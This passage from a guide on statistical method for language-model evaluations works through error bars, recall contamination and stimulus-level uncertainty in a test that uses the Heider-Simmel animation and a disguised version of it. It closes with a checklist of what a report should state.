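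Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share s from n independent answers as √(s(1 − s)/n). For the difference between two shares, the squared standard errors add up. The standard error of the model's drop is therefore:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200) = √0.0015 ≈ 0.039

The 95% confidence interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 20 ± 7.6 points, or about 12 to 28. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred answers. Newcombe's method is more reliable for small samples. It gives almost the same interval here, but the choice of method could matter with 20 answers per version.

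The model's drop is 17 points larger than the human drop. The human drop has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.9² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.2, and the interval is roughly 7 to 27 points. Even at the low end, the disguise lowered the model's score more than people's.

People who already know the film would distort this result. Suppose the tester added 50 people who knew it to each group. Those shown the original all tell the standard story, but those shown the disguised version don't recognise it and answer like everyone else. The share of people who tell the standard story for the original rises to about 90% (226 of 250), and the human drop rises to about 5 points. The difference between the model's drop and the human drop shrinks from 17 points to less than 15, although the model hasn't changed.

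### Why the drop is not the share of recall

The 17 points estimate the effect of the film's recognisable look, but part of that effect may come from a style cue rather than recall of the film. The disguise may also make the motion harder for the model to see, even if it makes little difference to people. The tester should therefore repeat the perception check on both versions and read the 60 answers about the disguised film that don't give the standard story. If most of these answers describe the events correctly in plain geometric terms, the model has followed the motion without interpreting it socially.

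The drop can also underestimate recall, because a model might recognise the sequence of events even with new shapes. Few other animations have a character that gets shut in an enclosure and later breaks its walls. After each answer, the tester can ask whether the clip resembles a known film. If the model often names Heider and Simmel for the disguised version, the disguise isn't good enough.

Even a perfect disguise wouldn't reveal the share of answers that came from recall. Suppose the model recalls the standard story for a share r of its answers to the original. For the rest, it reaches the story in some other way 70% of the time, as it does for the disguised version. Then:

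r + (1 − r) × 0.70 = 0.90

This gives r = 0.20/0.30, or about 67%. Recall would produce two thirds of the answers to the original, although the drop is only 20 points, because the model could have reached the same story without recall in most of those cases. But if the model uses recall only when it can't reach the story any other way, r is 20%. Both values fit the same scores, so a precise figure depends on assumptions that need their own tests, as with the m and d calculation for swapped roles.

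### Why 200 answers are still one stimulus

More answers make the estimate for this film more precise, but they provide little information about other animations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the tester's choice of questions. Averaging over more answers reduces only the first.

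The interval of 12 to 28 points is therefore reasonable for a claim about how this model responds to these two versions of the film with this prompt. It doesn't support a claim about how much the model relies on recall for famous animations in general, because the tester has tested only one.

Suppose the true drop varies between famous animations with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the uncertainty from repeated answers is the same as in the example. If the tester estimates the average drop from one film with 200 answers per version, the standard error is √(15² + 3.9²), or about 15.5 points. Collecting 2,000 answers per version only reduces it to about 15.0. Spreading the original 200 answers over 20 animations, with 10 per version for each, reduces it to about 5.1.

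Miller recommends using the clustered standard error when questions come in related groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, it was three times as large as the uncorrected standard error. But the correction doesn't work on a test with only one group. If all 200 answers are about one film, the formula gives a standard error close to zero, because there are no differences between films to measure.

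There probably aren't 20 animations as well known as the 1944 film. Cutting the film into its twelve scenes doesn't solve this, because a model that recognises one scene may recognise them all. The tester can instead limit the claim to this film and vary other parts of the test, for example by using ten disguises with 20 answers each. Using several disguises can show whether one of them, such as a particular set of stars, is unusually hard to follow.

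### What a report should state

A reader can judge the result only if the report states:

1. The model's exact version, its settings, the full prompt and whether web search was off.
2. Which copy of the film the model received, in what format and with how many frames, and exactly what the tester changed.
3. What the model already knew about the film, and how it did on the perception check for each version.
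4. The number of films, versions and answers per version, as separate figures.
5. The scoring rule and result for each of the three measures, including how refusals and unclear answers counted.
6. Everything in the judge's prompt, and how often the judge agreed with blinded human raters on each version.
7. How many people took part, how many knew the film, and the results with and without them.
8. The counts behind each percentage, the interval for each difference, and which comparisons the tester planned in advance.
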